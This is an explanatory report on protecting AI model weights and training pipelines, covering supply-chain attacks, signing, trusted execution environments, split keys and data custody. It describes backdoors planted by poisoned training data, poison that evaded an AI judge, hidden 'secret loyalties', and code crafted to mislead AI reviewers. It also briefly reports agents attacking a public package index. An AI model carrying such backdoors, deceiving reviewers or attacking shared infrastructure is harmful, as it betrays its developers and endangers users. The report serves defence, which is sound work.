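Hashes, the short codes that also protect the partners' joint log, link these steps. With SHA-256, a common hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If somebody changes the commit after review, its hash no longer matches and the approval no longer applies.

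Ortiz's device creates a *digital signature* from the commit's hash and his private key, much as a passkey signs a login challenge. A valid signature shows that somebody with his key signed exactly that commit, but not that the signer was Ortiz or that the code is harmless.

Review by a second person covers part of that gap. SLSA, a project that sets standards for software security, lists a case in which a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap added code that redirected money to the contractor. A signature would only have confirmed who wrote the code, but a reviewer could have caught the change.

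### What a build record proves

SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. SLSA's *Build* guidelines define four levels.

| Level | What the build system must do | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Produce provenance, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building the wrong version |
| 2 | Run on a hosted platform that signs the provenance | Changes to the program after the build |
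| 3 | Also stop builds from affecting one another, and keep the signing key away from the code being built | Tampering during the build |

An attack in May 2026 exploited the gap between levels 2 and 3. As SLSA (2026) explained, the attackers proposed a change to the code of TanStack, a family of web development tools. A badly configured test ran their code with the project's permissions. The code altered a store of downloaded packages that TanStack's release process also used. When that process next ran, the altered files took a login token from its memory and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages.

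Those files had valid provenance that named the right project, build system and release process. A level 3 platform would have blocked the attack by preventing one build from altering another's stored files. Monitoring could also have caught it quickly, because both release runs failed yet still produced packages.

Level 3 doesn't protect against malicious source code. In June 2026 an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added code outside the projects' main history. According to getcommit.dev, 32 malicious packages followed, all with valid provenance. A could guard against this if its admission check also required proof that a second person reviewed the commit. SLSA now has separate levels for such evidence about source code. A program's level also doesn't cover the packages inside it, so a level 3 program may contain a level 0 package.

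Signing keys are a target for theft. Sigstore, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lets a build system sign without keeping a long-lived key. The build system proves its identity with a short-lived token, gets a certificate for a new key, and signs with that key. A public log records the signature. Willison, a software developer who follows attacks on packages, published a log entry for his own software. The entry lists the code repository, the release process and the exact commit.

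A could search this log for signatures it never made. But competitors could also use the log to see when A released a new program, so a private Sigstore service would suit A better. Sigstore accepts a token even when a thief is using it, which is how the TanStack attackers got valid signatures.

A *reproducible build* produces an identical program every time from the same source and instructions. Since Ortiz's loader is B's own code, B could build it separately and compare the hash of its build with the hash of A's. If the hashes differed, something would have gone wrong in one of the builds. Google's OSS Rebuild project makes similar comparisons for popular open-source packages, after removing harmless differences such as how files are compressed. It covered about 9,500 packages when Willison counted them in July 2025. A match shows that the program came from the source, but any backdoor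 in the source will be in both builds.

### How LiteLLM's users got malware

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' AI models in the same way. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) identified three causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. LiteLLM's build did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so it ran a compromised one. Every step of the build shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which the compromised scanner could read.

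The attackers then appear to have uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the official build, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a server that did not belong to LiteLLM. Installing the second version was enough to run the malware. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI labs, later lost data.

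Users could not rely on the project's page for a warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the public report as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, concluded that attackers very likely controlled the account.

Accounts of the attack's length differ. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes, and an analysis that Willison cited counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gave 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time is probably right, because PyPI runs the index and broke its figure into stages. PyPI's download count averages about 780 a minute, a little under half of LiteLLM's usual rate. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching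 the latest version automatically.

Several ordinary checks would have stopped the attack.

| Check | Effect on the LiteLLM attack | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version with a hash | The user keeps the old, clean version | Somebody updates to a malicious version |
| Three-day delay before installing new versions | PyPI removes the malware before the user can install it | The malware stays hidden for more than three days |
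| Private mirror, A's own store of approved packages | A's users can't get a version that A hasn't approved | The mirror copies new versions automatically |
| Restricted build credentials | The scanner finds no release credentials to steal | Attackers take over the release step itself |
| Valid signature alone | None if the thieves can also sign | Attackers steal the signing key or token |

Pinning, which means naming the exact version to install, protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software. But of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% had not pinned it in a way that would have kept the malware out. Recording the hash as well as the version number matters because anyone with a project's publishing credentials can add a new file to an existing release. Until July 2026, PyPI allowed this even for old releases. It now rejects new files after 14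 days.

A delay works only if somebody else finds the malware first. Security researchers scan new packages on PyPI, so detection doesn't depend entirely on less cautious users getting infected. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so A would need a quick way to approve those, with a person checking that each fix is real.

Restricted credentials would have protected everyone, because the attackers would have had nothing to publish with. LiteLLM has since separated its build environments and begun moving to short-lived credentials. A survey by Filippo Valsorda, summarised by Willison, suggests that similar changes would help against some attacks elsewhere. Of 18 attacks on open-source projects in 2024 and 2025, about five began with stolen long-lived credentials, another five with phishing, and four with build processes that outsiders could trigger.

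A signature alone would have protected poorly against the attack, because LiteLLM kept its release credentials in an environment that the scanner could read, and a signing key stored there would have been equally vulnerable. Requiring provenance from LiteLLM's official build would have revealed the attackers' uploads, which skipped that build, but the same requirement would not have stopped the TanStack malware.

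A should therefore use a private mirror in its staging area, record the hash of every package, and wait a few days before approving new versions. The same rules should cover the tools that build, scan and sign A's programs. A malicious version of Axios, a popular package for web requests, reached the system OpenAI used to sign its Mac software, according to Adventures in Nodeland.

### No live coding in the enclave

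The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would apply the strictest admission check to weight enclaves. It would block all software there except programs that have passed testing and carry an approved signature. The AI chips would also check signatures, so an attacker who controlled the host computer could not load unapproved code onto them. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because a single unreviewed command might copy the weights.

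Signing each operation separately may not be enough. For example, if one approved operation copies a block of memory and another writes a block of memory to an output file, running them in the wrong order could leak part of the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check the order of operations, or combining operations into larger units that reviewers can examine as a whole. They leave open whether either approach would work for ordinary training and research.

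Outside the enclaves, the draft allows much faster work. Researchers and AI models can run experiments without full human review of the code, on real or virtual machines with few privileges. A faulty or malicious experiment might ruin its own results, but it could not read the protected weights.

These checks mainly slow down work that needs the weights, such as studying the model's internal activity. Suppose a researcher needs 15 attempts to get a program working. If each attempt takes five minutes in a live session, she finishes in 75 minutes. If testing and signing take three hours per attempt, she needs 45 hours. She could fix most of the mistakes on a small model outside the enclave. If only the last two attempts needed the real weights, the total would fall to about seven hours.

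A could also approve a general-purpose analysis program once and let researchers change its settings, such as which layer of the model to examine. Those settings must not include free-form code, or researchers could use the approved program to run unapproved code.

### What a model's signature covers

Model files need similar checks because some can run code. Files in pickle, a Python format long used for sharing models, can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens them. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. A should refuse pickle files, or convert them on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable. Some models also come with separate programs, which need the same review as Ortiz's code.

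A model usually consists of many files, including its weights, its settings and the tokenizer that divides text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sign them together. The signer hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so the signature check fails even if someone changes only the tokenizer. The list can include datasets, and the signer can use a company key or Sigstore.

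This is practical even for very large models. At an assumed 2 GB per second, one machine would take about 33 minutes to hash A's 4 TB of weights, and 20 machines sharing the work would take under two minutes. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs models during upload. Such a signature can't reveal changes made before the upload. Maruseac advises signing a model when it is trained and verifying it at every use.

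Signing guards against a "model swap" (Banerjee and Aarne, *AI Integrity*, 2026), in which an attacker trains a malicious copy of a model and replaces the real weights with it. Signing doesn't show that the training was free of tampering. If poisoned data had given A's model a backdoor, A would unknowingly sign the backdoored weights.

Checks during training are harder because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the weights and other details after each step, but acknowledge that storage would be a major obstacle. In a hypothetical run of 100,000 steps, A's weights alone would fill 400 petabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps would cut this to 400 terabytes. To check the steps in between, A would have to repeat them and get the same result, but large training runs are hard to repeat exactly.

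### Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

An attacker can also change a model without touching its files, by planting examples in its training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed barely depended on the model's size.

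Banerjee and Aarne, who describe this result, put the average length of the documents at 1,150 tokens, or about 287,000 tokens in total. By their rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, the poison made up about 0.0024% of the smallest model's data but only 0.00011% of the largest's. An attacker who can insert a fixed number of documents therefore doesn't lose influence as the dataset grows, while a defender has more data to search.

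The result may not apply to A, whose model has about 150 times as many parameters as the largest one tested. The study also used a simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Subtler behaviour, such as adding security flaws to code for one customer, might take more examples to train.

If the figure did hold, filtering would need to be extremely accurate. At 20 tokens per parameter, A would train on 40 trillion tokens. If a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker could still get 250 through by planting 250,000, which would be about 0.0007% of the data. If the filter also wrongly removed 1% of harmless text, A would lose 400 billion tokens.

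Some attacks leave little for a filter to find. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another experiment, a model learned a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in its training data. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find a backdoor, because the tester would have to include the trigger by chance. Methods that examine a model's internal activity can sometimes detect a backdoor.

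Public data is the easiest to poison, but the attacker can't be sure that a lab will use it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that someone with inside access to later training data can tailor examples to get past the lab's filters, and that labs may check this data less carefully. In the invented project, D's data workers have part of that access. If each worker labels 500 examples a day, a dishonest one could supply 250 bad examples in half a day.

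A should therefore record who produced each example, give some examples to a second worker, and hide the details of its filters from D. It could also plant known bad examples to check that the filters still work. If A later found a bad batch, it could use these records to find which model versions had used it and return to an earlier version.

### Proposals for protecting AI integrity

Banerjee and Aarne (June 2026) argue that companies and governments have focused too little on secret changes to AI systems compared with theft. They distinguish *sabotage*, which makes a model worse, from *subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from political bias, which testers can find fairly easily, to a "secret loyalty", in which the model acts in the attacker's interests without needing a trigger. They treat secret loyalties as a future danger and judge that current models cannot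 scheme in this way.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four layers of defence: securing the computers used for training, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring the model in use on the assumption that it may be compromised. All four are underdeveloped, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the security measures would slow companies down.

They therefore want the US government to do four things.

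- **Test defences.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the tests could become compulsory for companies with large federal contracts.
- **Write voluntary standards.** NIST would set three levels of protection against tampering, matched to the attackers in RAND's SL3 to SL5.
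- **Share warnings.** A new centre would pass information about attacks between agencies, AI developers and data-centre operators, with protection from antitrust law.
- **Fund research.** Government research agencies would hire three programme managers, one each for detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted AI.

The standards would help A most, because it could write them into its contracts with B, C and D. The other proposals fit a shared project less well. The proposed warning centre would include companies like A and B but not a hospital or a supplier of data workers, although an attack might begin with either. The government would classify the detailed test results and share only anonymous lessons with the participating companies, so C and D might learn nothing from the tests.

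### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Banerjee and Aarne cite reports that AI wrote 25% to 30% of new code at major technology companies. The creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported that AI wrote all of his contributions in December 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, which makes it hard for people to read every change. If A's programmers and their agents produced 40,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer could read 300 lines an hour, A would need about 17 full-time reviewers.

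A can reduce the work by matching the review to what the code can reach, much as the draft SL5 standard does. An experiment on a confined machine may need only automatic tests and an AI reviewer. People should still review programs that enter the enclave, and changes to the build system or the admission check. An agent working in the enclave's codebase should submit small changes, because a reviewer is unlikely to read 5,000 lines closely.

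Independent review also needs a clearer definition. If a programmer asks one agent to write a change and another to approve it, no second person has reviewed it. A should count whoever gave the agent its task as an author and require approval from another person. The commit should record both the person and the agent, like A's access logs.

AI reviewers can read far more code than people can, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside code may contain text designed to mislead an AI reviewer. If the same model writes and reviews the code, a backdoor in that model could affect both steps. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using models from different developers to check each other's work. This helps only to the extent that the models have different weaknesses, and they may share some if their developers trained them on the same poisoned public data.

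AI also gives attackers a new way to spread malware. A model may invent a package name, and an attacker who notices can publish malware under that name, which is called slopsquatting. A private mirror prevents this because the invented package is not on A's approved list. The machines that run agents' experiments also need limits on which external systems they can reach. Willison links to a report that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, the public index of Ruby packages, in May 2026.

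## Protecting weights on another organisation's machines

A's code checks run on B's computers, where an administrator who controls the operating system could normally switch them off or copy the weights from memory while the model was answering a question. Encrypting the weight files on disk doesn't prevent this copying, because the chips normally need the unencrypted weights to run the model. Some methods can calculate on encrypted numbers, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the slowdown at 100 to 10,000 times, so a one-second answer could take between 100 seconds and nearly three hours.

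*Confidential computing* is the practical alternative. It decrypts data only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), like the one that hid the evaluators' questions from Google. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps out every other program, including the operating system. A TEE is part of a single machine, so A would run TEEs on the machines inside its weight enclave, which is part of a network.

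### From power-on to decrypted weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is the fullest public description of how to do this for AI. In the invented project, the method works as follows.

1. A encrypts the weights and gives B the encrypted files. The key stays on a *key server*.
2. B switches on a machine. A security chip records the hash of each piece of start-up software before it runs, and combines the hashes into a *measurement*. This is called measured boot.
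3. The machine starts a TEE containing A's *loader*, a small program that can decrypt a model and run it. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
4. A's key server sends a random number. The hardware replies with an *attestation*, a signed statement containing the measurement, the random number and the loader's public key.
5. The key server checks the attestation. If everything is in order, it encrypts the weight key with the loader's public key and sends it.
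6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the protected processor and re-encrypts them for the trip to the accelerator, the chip that does most of the calculation. The accelerator decrypts them in its own protected memory.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for step 5. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement must match a value the verifier already trusts, and the random number must be fresh. Together with the encryption, these checks block the obvious attacks.

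| What an administrator at B might try | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Change the loader so that it saves the weights to disk | The measurement changes, and the key server refuses |
| Replay last week's attestation | It contains the wrong random number |
| Start the real loader with debugging tools switched on | The measurement covers that setting |
| Intercept the weight key on the network | Only the loader's private key can decrypt it |
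| Copy the encrypted weight files | They are unreadable without the weight key |

B can still switch the machine off. A TEE protects secrecy, and A needs a contract or a second supplier to protect its service.

A builds the loader itself and calculates the hashes so that it knows the right measurement in advance. The loader contains no secrets of its own, so A can show the source code to the other partners. D has a reason to read it because the loader also handles D's test questions. If the build is reproducible, D can confirm that the program B runs was built from the code D read.

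Attestation shows which code started, but not that the code is safe. A loader with a bug that wrote weights into an error log would pass every check. If A found such a bug and released a corrected loader, it would also have to delete the old measurement from the key server's list. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, receive the key, and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

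### Where to keep the key

The key server decides who can read the weights, so its location matters as much as the TEE. There are three main options.

| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| B's own key-storage service | Easiest to set up; it may already know how to check attestations | B, or a thief with A's cloud administrator account, can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
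| A machine that A owns | B can't change the rules | A has to build a secure server, check attestations correctly and protect the connection |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected hardware | Hard to build, because some TEEs have no storage that survives a restart |

The first option is convenient, but it makes A rely on B, which A was trying to avoid. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively make the third option necessary. A's project is aiming for a lower security level, so a machine of A's own is the sensible choice. A could keep it disconnected except when a model has to start, and log every release of the key.

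Encrypted weights still need guarding, because a thief could store them for years in the hope that the key leaks or the encryption fails. An unencrypted backup elsewhere would make these protections pointless.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's research on a design that keeps most of the model-serving software outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it often without affecting security. A small loader runs on a separate virtual machine and appears to the rest of the system as an accelerator. It accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them.

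The design would reduce the amount of software that could leak A's weights, but A would still have to trust B. Not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, and Anthropic judged the technology for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators immature. In the meantime, Anthropic would rely on its computing providers to secure the building and the *hypervisor*, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. In A's case, B's administrators control both.

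Anthropic called this a sketch of early work. It also said the loader might limit outbound data, or run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier.

### Who A still has to trust

Even with full hardware support, A depends on the chip makers, who design the protection and issue the keys that sign attestations. Outsiders can't easily check their work. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), existing AI programs run unchanged in NVIDIA's protected mode, but the proprietary system behind it is hard for security researchers to study because it is complex and opaque.

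A also depends on B for physical security, and on everyone who can change the loader or the key server's rules, including A's own staff. Some cloud companies promise that their operators have no access to customers' machines. Outsiders can rarely verify this, although Amazon had the security firm NCC Group review its claims.

The links between accelerators also need protection. If each accelerator held 200 GB, A's 2 TB of weights would need at least ten, and intermediate results would pass between them constantly. In Protected PCIe mode, one way of using several accelerators together, this traffic is unencrypted. The reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that an attacker with physical access could read the traffic, but adds that the necessary equipment may be hard to obtain. A should require a mode that encrypts these links.

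### Costs and current use

Encryption slows data transfers between protected chips. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a buffer that stages encrypted transfers between the processor and the accelerator. A finished model needs few large transfers, because the weights cross once at start-up and later transfers are mostly questions and answers. If encryption cut the transfer speed from 50 GB per second to 10, loading A's weights would take 200 seconds instead of 40, which hardly matters for a model that then runs for weeks.

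Training is more exposed to slowdown, because accelerators exchange gradients after every step. Each 1% of slowdown would add $216,000 to the cost of the hypothetical 30-day job on 10,000 chips. The actual slowdown is uncertain, and in May 2026 Forough and colleagues still listed the performance overhead of protecting accelerators at the scale of large language models as an open problem. Older measurements on CPUs alone don't settle it, since accelerators now do most of the computation. A should time its own jobs with the protection on and off before it signs a contract with B.

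Companies already sell protected inference. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the service protects the processor and accelerator, and that a separate Intel service checks the attestations. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model so that auditors can confirm it doesn't leak data.

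The service described in Cohere's *Security Model* is meant to keep customers' questions and answers from everyone else, including Cohere. A instead wants to keep weights from the company that runs the machines. The same hardware can do either job, but a product that does one doesn't necessarily do the other.

NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, launched on 21 October 2026, is closer to what A needs. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets developers of leading models use dedicated servers at outside cloud companies while protecting the model and the data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, gives a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch protected services by mid-2027.

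There is less evidence about training. A 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, cited by Forough and colleagues, found that 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. Reported uses included training, but such a survey can't show whether anyone has trained a very large model this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left training out of their design.

This is a serious omission for A, which trains on B's machines. If the weights were unprotected during training, B's staff could have copied them before A encrypted them. A would have to either train inside TEEs and accept the slowdown, or guard the training machines closely and destroy every unencrypted copy afterwards.

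### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the TEEs of Intel (SGX and TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP), which make most server processors. All three attacks required somebody to open the server and attach a device.

| Attack | What it broke | Result | Reported cost of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on older servers | Stole the key that signs attestations | Under $1,000 |
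| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD's equivalent on older servers | Gained access to protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on current servers | Stole attestation keys and defeated NVIDIA's attestation too | Under $1,000 |

The details of WireTap come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SecurityWeek also quoted the researchers behind TEE.fail, who explained that NVIDIA's protection relies on the processor's TEE, so breaking the processor's attestation also breaks the accelerator's.

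A stolen attestation key is worse than a single leak because the thief can sign a statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine TEE running A's loader. A's key server would then send the weight key to an unprotected machine. The thief could use a second-hand server with the same kind of chip instead of one of B's. A can prevent this by accepting attestations only from the machines that B registered at installation. Intel (2025) likewise notes that platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control.

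Registration doesn't help against B's own technicians, who can most easily open a registered server. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the Battering RAM attack with the University of Birmingham, named data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for the attack and said that it leaves no trace.

### How the chip makers responded

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel didn't plan to register either WireTap or Battering RAM as a vulnerability, but it recommended a memory-integrity mode, available on its newer server processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the later attack also affected those newer processors, and it did not change its position.

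AMD planned no fix for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It said the same in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice that credits members of the Battering RAM team. But in December 2025 AMD released updates for a different flaw that also required physical access, as its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records, although it considered that flaw out of scope too.

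The companies had published these limits beforehand, so their response has some merit, but buyers understand the promise to be broader. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article about the three attacks, criticised both makers and users of TEEs for exaggerated claims. An industry body says confidential computing aims to make attacks on a running TEE uneconomic. A device costing less than $1,000 is cheap compared with weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, though a thief would also have to bribe or plant a technician and get the device in unnoticed.

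Some attacks don't require opening the server. AMD's *SNPeek* concerns software that infers secrets from a protected machine's observable behaviour, which AMD also considers out of scope. In 2026 researchers disclosed Fabricked, an attack that a malicious cloud company could use to read protected memory on AMD machines and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* explains that the attack starts from firmware that AMD treats as untrusted. AMD's protections were therefore meant to stop it, which makes it more worrying for A than an attack AMD considers out of scope. Attestations include the version of a machine's firmware, so A's key server can at least refuse machines that lack the latest updates.

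A should treat TEEs as strong protection against B's remote administrators but weak protection against anyone who can open a server unobserved, so locked cages, cameras and escorts for technicians are still necessary.

### What the draft SL5 standard wants from chips

Thiergart and colleagues found that accelerators on sale in March 2026 fell short in three ways. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation relies on the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who breaks the processor can gain access to the accelerator. The commercial designs are not intended to protect against physical attacks. And nothing stops an attacker from combining approved operations in a harmful order.

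Under the draft, each accelerator would hold its own identity key, block the host computer from its memory, and check other accelerators directly before exchanging data with them. It would also resist or detect tampering, and might erase its secrets if somebody opened it. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows how an accelerator could work without trusting the host's processor at all.

A can't add any of this to chips it already rents. Such features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge labs to approach chip makers while designs can still change. They also urge labs to test a sample of each delivery, and they list the arrival of suitable accelerators in time as an open question. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, and a purpose-built, tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Several of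 the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells AI security services.

### Requiring two people

Somebody at A can change the key server's rules, however good the hardware is. A might therefore require dual authorisation to approve a new loader, add a machine to the list, or move weights on a drive.

A short list of people allowed to approve is clearly safer than a long one. At Nevo's figure of 98% confidence in each person, the chance that at least two are untrustworthy is about 26% if 50 people can approve and about 0.4% if only five can. Both figures overstate the risk, because two dishonest people would still have to find each other.

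The draft SL5 standard would require at least one person from the most thoroughly vetted group to take part in any operation on weights. The NIST guidance it builds on suggests rotating pairs of approvers, so that two people don't get used to approving whatever the other asks. It also warns against requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. One person at A should therefore be able to shut the model down, even if two people are needed to start it.

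Software can enforce the two-person rule, but an administrator who controls that software might fake the second approval. Splitting the key between two people is stronger because no administrator can bypass the missing half. Suppose the key is 7, and all sums keep only the remainder after division by 17. One person holds a random number, 11, and the other holds 13. The two numbers add up to 24, which leaves a remainder of 7, the key. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key. But if either person loses their number, nobody can decrypt the weights again.

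### Shamir's scheme

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more forgiving method in 1979. It hides the secret in a curve and gives each holder one point on it. To let any two holders recover the key 7, the person who creates the shares picks a random slope, say 5, and uses a straight line:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* (mod 17)

The three shares, taken modulo 17, are *f*(1) = 12, *f*(2) = 17, which reduces to 0, and *f*(3) = 22, which reduces to 5. The secret is *f*(0), the point where the line crosses the vertical axis.

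Suppose the second holder is away. The first and third have the points (1, 12) and (3, 5), so the slope is

(5 − 12) / (3 − 1) = −7/2

Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, and 10/2 = 5. Going back one step from the first point gives 12 − 5 = 7, which is the key.

One share is useless on its own. For every possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one slope gives the first holder a share of 12, so all 17 keys remain equally likely. To require three holders, the creator adds a random multiple of *x*², because it takes three points to determine such a curve. Real systems use the same method with a prime far larger than 17. A 256-bit key that unlocks 2 TB of weights is only 32 bytes long, and each share is about the same size.

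### Choosing a custody rule

Requiring more holders makes theft harder, but it also makes the owners more likely to be unable to use their own key. The table uses invented figures, with a 5% chance that a thief compromises each holder and a 10% chance that each holder is unavailable, all independently.

| Who must take part | Chance that a thief gets the key | Time the key is unusable |
|---|---|---|
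| One sole holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
| A, plus either C or D | 0.5% | 11% |

Any three of five is much better than a sole holder on both counts. The thief's chance is the probability of compromising three, four or five holders:

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

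The rule in the last row gives A a veto. This makes commercial sense because A owns the weights and wouldn't want the others to unlock them without it. But it also means that nobody can use the key when A is unavailable. B gets no share of the key under this rule because it already has the encrypted files and the machines. In practice, A might prefer to split the key among five of its own senior staff in different offices and give C and D no say.

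These figures are too low if the holders share a supplier, as are estimates of breaches among the partners generally. Suppose all five holders store their shares in the same brand of device, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw exposes all five shares. The thief's chance of success under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, almost all of it from that flaw. Requiring four shares instead of three would barely reduce this risk, but buying devices from different makers would reduce it far more, provided the devices didn't contain the same chip or software.

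Shares also become riskier with age, because a thief can collect them one at a time. If the 5% is a yearly risk, the chance of losing three shares within three years is about 2.3%. The holders can prevent this by refreshing their shares. In the small example, they could add 3*x* to the line, which changes the shares from 12, 0 and 5 to 15, 6 and 14 but leaves the key at 7. An old share no longer works with a new one. If the holders refresh their shares every year and reliably delete the old ones, the three-year risk falls to about 0.35%.

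None of this protects weights that the machine has already decrypted. If the model restarts once a month, the holders decide whether to allow a restart 12 times a year, but the weights stay decrypted in memory nearly all year. A thief who breaks into the running TEE can copy them without any shares, and the holders can't undo the theft by refusing the next restart.

### Weights that belong to several countries

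Split keys are most attractive when no single organisation should control the model. Suppose five governments pay for one model and keep it in a single data centre. Each could run its own key server and check the machine's attestation itself. If the attestation passed, the government would encrypt its share of the key so that only the loader could read it, and the loader would combine any three shares inside the TEE. No government could start the model alone, and a court order against one of them wouldn't produce the key.

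Several proposals supply parts of this arrangement. Anthropic says it is exploring systems in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, which ties weights to particular hardware. It is an early design, and its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues for combining chip attestation with an international institution that functions like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That argument is mainly about supervising models that anyone can download, but such an institution could also hold a share or inspect the site.

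The weights are hardest to protect from the country where the data centre stands. Its government could send people to open the servers while the model was running, and the 2025 attacks suggest that current TEEs wouldn't stop them. The other four could station their own guards at the data centre and insist on chips that erase their keys when somebody opens the case. They could also split the model between data centres in two countries so that neither held all the weights, but the two halves would have to exchange data for every token the model produced.

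## Training on data that cannot leave its owner

If C hands over its patient records, it can't be sure of getting every copy back, which is much the same problem A has with its weights. Keeping the files in Germany solves only part of this, because a model can memorise some of its training data. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and let them continue each one ten times. A model trained on the documents reproduced 1.6% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on them. Another model, trained on a small dataset for 100 passes, reproduced 60%. An attacker would need the opening words of a patient's letter to try this, but hospital letters often begin in a standard way.

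C could contribute in four ways, some of which work together.

### Bringing the researchers to the records

In a *secure research environment*, approved people analyse records on the owner's systems and take away only checked results. Many British environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of work at the national statistics office. Its five tests are whether the people are trustworthy, the project is worthwhile, the setting is secure, the data reveal no more than necessary, and the outputs identify nobody. A table of average ages would usually pass the last test, but a table showing one 93-year-old with a rare cancer would fail it.

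The university hospital in Hamburg (UKE) runs an environment called the Datenhotel, or "data hotel". *Sichere Verarbeitungsumgebungen am UKE* (Gewehr, 2026) describes the process, which works roughly as follows.

1. A researcher selects the data for a question in a web browser.
2. The hospital's data centre separates names and other identifying details from the medical data, and links the two with a temporary number.
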